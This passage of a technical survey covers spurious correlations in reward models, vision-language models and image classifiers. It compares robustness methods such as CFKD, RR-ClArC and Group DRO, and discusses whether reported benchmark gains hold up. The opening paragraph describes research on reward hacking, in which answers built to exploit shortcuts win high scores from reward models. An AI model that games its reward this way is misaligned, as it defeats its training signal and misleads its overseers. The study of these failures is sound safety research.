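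*HARVE* (2026) introduced 1,203 pairs of good and "hacked" answers covering 13 patterns and tested eight reward models on them, finding severe failures in particular categories. Its remedy uses a few such pairs to find directions associated with hacking, then removes those directions from the weights that compute the final score. The method resembles P-ClArC's projection for image classifiers.

### When a relevant quality is treated as irrelevant

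Whether a quality is relevant depends on the prompt. Format matters in the global-warming example because the user asked for a table. In another example from Srivastava and colleagues, the user asks for a natural-language description of a house's plumbing. The rejected answer is a bare list, and a reward model biased towards lists might give it the higher score.

If the language model had left format off its list for the global-warming question, Crome would have created no pair in which the answer is ranked lower because its table was removed. The reward model could learn only from the original preferences that removing the table makes the answer worse, while the ties would teach it that formatting adds no reward to off-topic answers.

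The mistake would be worse in a method that edits supposedly irrelevant qualities directly. The method would pair the table with the same content in prose, as two answers to the original question, and label them a tie. Training a language model on the resulting scores would then not favor providing the table. If the misclassified quality were a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, training might not penalize the language model for leaving it out.

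A paraphrase meant to change only the style can also alter the substance, which is one reason Srivastava and colleagues prefer ties on unrelated questions. The opposite error, treating an irrelevant quality as relevant, would strengthen the shortcut. Edits that added lists to the plumbing answer would count as improvements, much as Decompose-and-Compose labels images by their backgrounds when its causal flag is wrong. The experiments vary the editor and the type of tie but not whether the list of qualities is correct, so the size of either effect is unknown.

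### Co-occurring objects in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in words. It learns from huge, varied collections instead of a dataset with one label to predict, so there are no groups to count as in Waterbirds. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, therefore look for spurious features by testing the trained model:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant.
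2. An object detector ranks photographs by how clearly they show each one.
3. The vision-language model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present, for the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking.
4. The suggestion that produces the largest difference between the two ends becomes the cue for that object.

They do this separately for photographs that contain the object and photographs that do not. These are the results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, averaged over types of object:

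| Model | Object found, with cue | Object found, without cue | Absent object reported, with cue | Absent object reported, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect somewhat, although Hosseini and colleagues found that the differences exceeded a random baseline. Objects may also be smaller or harder to see in unusual places, as in CounterAnimals. That can't explain the large differences in the last two columns, where the object is absent from every photograph. Qwen3.5, released in 2026, did better than the older Qwen2-VL on COCO but more often reported absent objects in ImageNet photographs with the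 cue (18.8% against 12.1%). Because the cues differ between models, these figures don't reliably rank them.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from model errors instead of suggested cues. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept 124 whose errors they could trace to a spurious feature. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is visible. For each question, they also generated ten new images with the same misleading feature.

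All 15 models tested, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below the guessing rate of 40.7% on the original 124 questions. This is partly because of how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, which had already failed them. The generated images are a somewhat fairer test, although three of the models were also used to help select them. o4-mini did best on these images, scoring 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

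A familiar object can also be a misleading cue. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of well-known subjects, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas-like logo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17.1% accuracy on the altered ones. In 75.7% of cases, they gave the answer that was correct for the familiar version. GPT-5 and Grok-4 performed similarly poorly.

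*HII-DPO* (2026) removed prominent objects from images and found that models still described the missing objects, based on the rest of the scene. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies links between objects and backgrounds as an important cause of such errors and tries to make models unlearn those links. *SPELUNKA* (2026) searches for links that nobody had suggested by captioning images, grouping the things mentioned and testing each group against a chosen target. The detailed figures above come mostly from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 make these mistakes.

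### Stepwise prompting, masking and cropping

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. Yang and colleagues compared it with a prompt that told the model to list possible spurious features first and then answer without relying on them. These are the accuracies on the 124 original questions:

| Model | Direct question | Step by step | Warned about spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
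| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 25.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5% | 33.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.9% | 37.9% | 51.6% |

The warning helped more, but the best result was only 11 points above guessing. Hosseini and colleagues tried five prompting strategies, and none eliminated the gap. When Qwen2-VL described the image before answering, it reported absent objects less often when the cue was present (4.0% instead of 9.5%). But it also found fewer real objects when the cue was missing (82.3% instead of 91.9%), so the improvement came partly from saying yes less often overall.

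Reasoning can even undo a correct observation. *ReactBench* (2026) describes a model that identified an altered feature early in its reasoning, then reverted to the usual one. Vo and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of their questions, but even longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy.

Removing the background worked better, raising average accuracy in the experiment by Vo and colleagues from 17.1% to 38.1% and more than halving the share of answers that matched the familiar version. For flags and game boards, however, the change also made the subject look less familiar, so the background may not account for the whole gain. Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only from 23.2% to 25.1%. The model used these tools on 29.7% of the questions, which suggests that it often failed to detect when cropping or zooming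 was needed.

Masking objects can also help if the program uses the masked image for comparison. *Mask What Matters* (2026) hides the most prominent objects and lowers the scores of words that the model would still produce without seeing those objects. This reduced reports of absent objects in two models on two benchmarks, without retraining. In cluttered scenes, the method can hide too much or too little.

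It is not clear which part of these models causes the shortcuts. Hosseini and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the output of a vision encoder, which converts an image into vectors, and found that the classifiers depended on cues about as much as the full Qwen2-VL did. Better prompts cannot restore information that the encoder has lost. But when Vo and colleagues fitted such classifiers to count legs, the classifiers were 95.3% accurate, so in that case the language model seems to have overridden information that the encoder had captured.

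Further training had the largest effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated images containing some of the spurious features and tested them on features left out of the training. Llama-3.2's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original questions but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary ones. The fall may have occurred because the obvious answer was wrong in nearly all the training examples, so the model learned to avoid obvious answers in general. With ordinary questions mixed into the training data, accuracy rose only to 71.2% on the original questions but fell only to 64.7% on ordinary ones.

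## How well the reported gains hold up

Methods tested on the same benchmark often use very different amounts of extra resources. This table lists what the main methods need besides images or texts with ordinary class labels.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, LISA | All images | For tuning | – |
| CRM | All images, with every attribute labelled | For tuning | – |
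| Background repainting (Yadav and colleagues) | All images | For tuning | Segmentation and diffusion models, list of backgrounds |
| P-ClArC, RR-ClArC | Spurious feature labelled in some images | For tuning | – |
| DFR | None | For fitting and tuning | – |
| Just Train Twice | None | For tuning | – |
| Decompose-and-Compose | None | For tuning and the causal flag | – |
| DDB | None | For tuning | Segmentation and diffusion models |
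| SAGE | None | None | CLIP and a diffusion model |
| MaskTune, CoBalT | None | None | – |
| CFKD | None | None | Diffusion model, teacher who judges edited images |
| SHIFT | None | None | Sparse autoencoder, person who judges features |
| OCCAM, label-free | None | None | Segmentation model and CLIP |
| OCCAM, label-aided | None | None | The same, plus the true label of every test image |

Four of these methods avoid group labels only in training and still use them for validation. These validation labels matter a great deal, since Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when its developers tuned it by average accuracy instead. Some comparisons also use group labels for methods that do not require them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested many methods on UrbanCars, the dataset of city and country cars, and stopped training each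 one at the point where its worst-group validation accuracy was highest, even if the method itself used no information about shortcuts.

Methods that use no group labels often get the same information in another form. For example, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) uses pairs of images that differ only in the spurious attribute, such as a portrait and a copy with the person's gender changed. Creating these pairs requires knowing which attribute to vary. The pairs often amount to less than 3% of the training data. If the network's predictions differ within too many pairs, the method shrinks the ordinary training step and prioritizes a step that makes the paired images' features more similar.

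### Different versions of MetaShift

MetaShift scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the methods had the same labels. For ERM, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 61.3%, Luo and colleagues 64.2%, the *DDB* paper 67.0%, and Fazla and Hashemi 73.2%. The reported accuracy of Group DRO varies even more, from 66.0% in Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues' paper to 80.7% in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments with all groups present.

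Differences in training could explain a few points, but the datasets also differ. MetaShift is a large collection from which researchers select their own subsets. In the version that Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues used, the surroundings in the test images never occur in training. Mahajan and colleagues used a version in which the training data can include every test group, which makes the problem easier. A score of 78% could therefore be excellent on one version and mediocre on the other.

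Copying baselines from earlier papers makes this problem harder to notice. Yadav and colleagues list the same MetaShift figures for ERM, DFR, LISA and Decompose-and-Compose as Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues. But they use DDB's data splits, and DDB's ERM baseline is 5.7 points higher. Their gain over ERM is 20.4 points with the baseline they list and 14.7 with DDB's.

### A comparison with very few minority examples

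Delzer and Bender compared five methods under harsher conditions than the usual benchmarks. They limited most datasets to 800 training and 200 validation images, and gave both sets the same very strong correlation. Each dataset except the last has two versions:

- **Symmetric.** The spurious feature takes one value in 98% of the first class and the opposite value in 98% of the second, so there are two minority groups.
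- **Asymmetric.** The first class is evenly split between the two values, while 98% of the second class has the same value, so there is one minority group.

Each minority group has eight training images and two validation images. The tasks are to judge how bright a small square is regardless of the background (Squares), whether a person is smiling regardless of a watermark, whether a person has blond hair regardless of gender, and whether tissue is cancerous regardless of the hospital's colour cast (Camelyon17). The fifth dataset, Follicles, is the real collection of rat ovary images, in which size correlates with growth stage. It has 1,507 images, with 7.8% in the smallest group.

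For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained a small network, a ResNet-18, from scratch with ERM and started every method from it. Ordinary validation accuracy did not reveal the shortcuts these networks had learned. On symmetric Camelyon17, the network scored 99.0% on the validation images, but on the test set it averaged 55.3% over the four groups and scored 9.2% on the worst.

Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, need a direction v that represents the spurious feature inside the network. Delzer and Bender estimate v from images of a single class, so that differences between the classes do not leak into it. P-ClArC removes this direction from every image's vector. RR-ClArC leaves the vectors alone and trains the network to ignore the direction, using the loss

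$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [m\cdot f(a)]\cdot v\big)^2$$

where a is the vector at the chosen layer, f(a) contains the class scores, and m sets the weight of each class. The gradient gives the rate at which the weighted scores change as a changes. If it is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the penalty before scaling by λ is (1.2 + 0.8)² = 4. A gradient of (2, −1.5) is at right angles to v and incurs no penalty.

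The following results use true group labels for every method except CFKD, which needs none. Each cell gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, followed by worst-group accuracy in brackets, both in percent.

| Dataset | Original | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
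| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
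| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

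Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD was the most consistent method. It had the highest average accuracy over the groups on six of the nine datasets and came second on two. Across all nine, it raised this average by 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. Its lead is smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first on four datasets. On asymmetric Camelyon17 it did not help, and worst-group accuracy fell by almost six points. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging the edited tissue images requires a specialist.

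DFR did poorly largely because of how the experiment was designed. DFR's developers recommend retraining the last layer on held-out images, but Delzer and Bender gave it 32 of the original training images, eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR came within 1.2 points of CFKD.

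### Finding group labels automatically

Delzer and Bender then repeated the comparison without true group labels. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes an attribution map for every image and sorts the maps into clusters. If a network judges some images by a watermark and others by the mouth, the two kinds of map should form separate clusters. A person then decides which cluster reflects a shortcut.

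The clustering programs almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps and outlined most clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for. The labels were nearly perfect for Squares. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. On Blond, the maps clustered by background colour instead of gender and yielded no usable labels.

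These are the results with the SpRAy labels, in the same format. CFKD's results do not change.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 (5.0) | 64.2 (49.0) | 76.1 (39.7) | 86.8 (75.2) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.8 (45.2) | 76.8 (56.0) | 76.2 (32.2) | 90.4 (73.8) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 54.0 (18.8) | 59.6 (40.8) | 64.6 (34.6) | 57.0 (12.6) |
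| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 77.5 (57.5) | 77.0 (38.6) | 76.5 (32.2) | 75.8 (34.7) |
| Follicles | 76.1 (66.7) | 73.5 (59.3) | 78.3 (66.7) | 68.8 (45.8) |

Most scores fell, and RR-ClArC did worse than the uncorrected network on Follicles. Some scores rose, however, and better labels cannot explain the increases. For example, RR-ClArC gained 7.2 points on symmetric Squares, although the two sets of labels were almost the same.

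### Choosing a model with two minority examples

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this instability to the validation set. When a minority group has only two validation images, one image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the groups by 12.5 points. A search over many settings will then tend to select a model that scored well by chance.

In the symmetric datasets, a model that guesses at random on minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority validation images correctly. If someone tries five independent settings, the chance that at least one such model classifies all four correctly is 28%. With 100 settings, it is 99.8%. This fits the experiments, in which Group DRO gave fairly steady results when Delzer and Bender tried five values of one setting, whereas RR-ClArC required a large search and its results varied widely.

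The selected model was sometimes not the best one available. On Follicles with true labels, the selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, but changing only how v was estimated would have given 81.1%. On Smiling with SpRAy labels, the RR-ClArC model that ranked twelfth on the validation set would have done about as well on the test set as the best model trained with true labels. The imperfect SpRAy labels were therefore good enough for training a model but not for selecting the best one.

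CFKD avoids the problem because it selects a model using the teacher's feedback instead of validation accuracy. However, the teacher was again a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images for each 1,000-image dataset.

### How independent is the comparison?

Bender also developed CFKD, and both he and Delzer helped write the 2025 paper on it. That paper's figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC on the four symmetric datasets and Follicles match those in the 2026 study. The 2026 study's new evidence comes mainly from the asymmetric datasets and the SpRAy labels.

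DFR is the main exception. On Follicles it scored 73.3% in the 2025 paper and 82.7% in the 2026 study, which reduced CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2. On symmetric Camelyon17, DFR's score fell from 71.9% to 63.2%. Differences this large between two papers from the same group suggest that the ranking depends a good deal on how the experimenters set up each method.

The ranking may also depend on the starting network. When Bender and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 test with a linear classifier on top of UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, CFKD's lead over DFR shrank from 6.8 points to 1.6. DFR and RR-ClArC also improved faster than CFKD with more data, although both remained below it. The study is therefore good evidence that familiar remedies can fail when minority examples are very scarce, but weaker evidence that CFKD would lead by as much elsewhere.

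### Several shortcuts at once

Each of these datasets has one designated shortcut, but UrbanCars has two. The background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. Li and colleagues made the two matches independent, so both hold in 90.25% of images, exactly one holds in 9.5%, and neither holds in 0.25%. *ExMap* reports 4,000 training images per class, so neither match holds in ten images of each type of car.

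When the background and a second object in a car image are both shortcuts, worst-group accuracy does not show which one a model uses, because both usually mislead in the worst group. Li and colleagues therefore measure a separate accuracy gap for each shortcut and for the pair. Ignoring one shortcut when defining the groups can hide a failure altogether. *ExMap* includes tests that do this, merging the eight groups defined by car, background and second object into four. On a balanced test set, a model that used only the second object would score 0% on the worst of the eight groups but 50% on each of the four groups defined by car and background.

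Li and colleagues found that methods designed to reduce one shortcut often made models rely more on another. An example from Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, shows how this can happen. In simplified form, a linear model has one training example. A core feature and two spurious features all equal 1, and the correct output is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and gradient descent tends to find the one with the smallest sum of squares:

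| | Core feature | First spurious feature | Second spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features available | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| First spurious feature removed | 1 | – | 1 |

Removing the first spurious feature increases the weight on the second by half. Khani and Liang observed the same effect in a network trained on CelebA portraits to predict whether a person wears lipstick. Removing hair colour as a clue made the network less robust to changes in whether the person wears earrings.

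Li and colleagues also discovered a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, so networks learned to associate such watermarks with cartons. To measure this, the researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation photograph.

| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Drop with watermark | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
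|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 26.7 points | 40 points |
| ResNet-50, trained on altered textures | 60.1% | 17.3 points | 52 points |
| ResNet-50, trained with CutMix | 78.5% | 14.8 points | 22 points |
| CLIP ViT-L | 76.5% | 4.4 points | 12 points |

Training on altered textures is meant to stop a network from relying on texture. It seems to have strengthened the link between watermarks and cartons, since the last column rises from 40 to 52 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of each class, so the 12-point rise represents six photographs, and the watermark reduced overall accuracy less than it did without this training. These results are therefore weak evidence that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. CutMix, which pastes patches from one training image into another, reduced both the accuracy loss and the link to cartons,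 although it doesn't target watermarks.

Later results are mixed. Alavi found that varying only the backgrounds in Waterbirds made a network somewhat worse on images with a misleading watermark. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut performed between models trained with only one of them. The weaker watermark shortcut made the model rely somewhat less on the background, so adding a second shortcut does not always reduce performance.

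Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, give more recent UrbanCars figures, averaged over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. "Matching" means accuracy on images where the shortcuts agree with the label.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, matching | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.8% | 98.1% | 47.7% | 98.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 88.2% | 96.4% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
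| DFR | 89.8% | 97.0% | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 95.8% | 68.9% | 94.9% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | – | – | 72.1% | 96.2% |
| Cue removed from the image | 85.7% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 90.7% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 97.2% | 77.3% | 96.5% |

The familiar remedies gained more over ERM on UrbanCars than on Waterbirds, but they still ended up 22 to 24 points lower. Wang and Lu do not separate the two shortcuts here, so these figures do not show whether any method strengthened one of them.

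Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble alters images in a different way for each known shortcut and combines several last-layer classifiers. It requires a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset replaces the part of the network's internal grid that corresponds to the cue with an estimate of what the network would have computed without the cue. It selects the layer separately for each image, because in later layers the cue's influence has spread too far for a local change to undo. It needs a mask of the cue for every test image, so it cannot help with an unknown shortcut.

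CFKD could in principle correct several shortcuts together, since it edits each image in several ways. Delzer and Bender did not test this and describe the effect of multiple shortcuts as an open question.

### The cost of removing context

Removing the cue from the image lowered accuracy on matching images by 5.1 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on UrbanCars. Some loss is unsurprising because the background helps when the core feature is noisy, and removing the cue can damage the object or leave an image unlike those in training. Khani and Liang proved that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even when neither of these explanations applies.

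In their example, three core features determine the output exactly: y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. A spurious feature s adds no information, because it is itself a combination of the core features: s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. There is one training example, with z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. A model without s fits it by giving z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of 0. A model with s can fit it with smaller weights, namely 1 on z₁ and 1 on s. Replacing s with its formula shows what this second model has learned:

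$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + 2z_2 - 2z_3$$

| Core feature | Correct weight | Without s | With s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z₃ | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. Without s, the model treats them as irrelevant. With s, it happens to get z₂ right and z₃ badly wrong. Removing s therefore hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. In general, for examples that vary only in an unseen feature k, removal increases the squared error when

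$$(\theta_k - w\beta_k)^2 < \theta_k^2$$

where θ_k is the correct weight, w is the model's weight on s, and β_k is the weight of feature k in the formula for s.

Even when groups are equal in size, removing a spurious feature can help or harm accuracy. Khani and Liang proved that, with fewer training examples than features, one usually cannot tell which will happen from the values of the spurious feature s and the target y alone. For almost any set of those values, there are core features for which removal helps on some test data and harms on other test data.

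In tests of neural networks on CelebA, paired handwritten digits, and a collection of toxic and harmless comments, removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy. The effect varied widely by group, with gains of up to 30% for some and losses of 7% for others.

The proofs behind this argument concern noiseless linear regression with too little data to determine the weights. If training examples varied in z₂ and z₃, both models could learn the correct weights. Keeping s also helps only while s remains tied to the core features. For a test example with z = (0, 1, 0), s should be 2, and the second model correctly outputs 2. If someone changes s to −2, as when pasting a bird onto a new background, the output becomes −2. Khani and Liang found that changing the spurious feature at test time substantially reduced the accuracy of networks that used it.

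Their own remedy is self-training. One model, which uses s, labels additional unlabelled examples, and a second model learns from those labels without relying on s. In their experiments, the second model was about as accurate on average as the first and did not depend on the spurious feature. But it can inherit the first model's mistakes, such as the weight of −2 on z₃, so groups that would have benefited from removing s may not benefit.

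The loss of accuracy on matching images also depends on how a method removes the feature. Evidence Reset reduced this accuracy by 0.9 points on Waterbirds and 1.8 on UrbanCars, far less than removing the cue from the image did. Janouskova and colleagues instead kept the context and decided for each image whether to use it, though that choice is unreliable when the background is always misleading.
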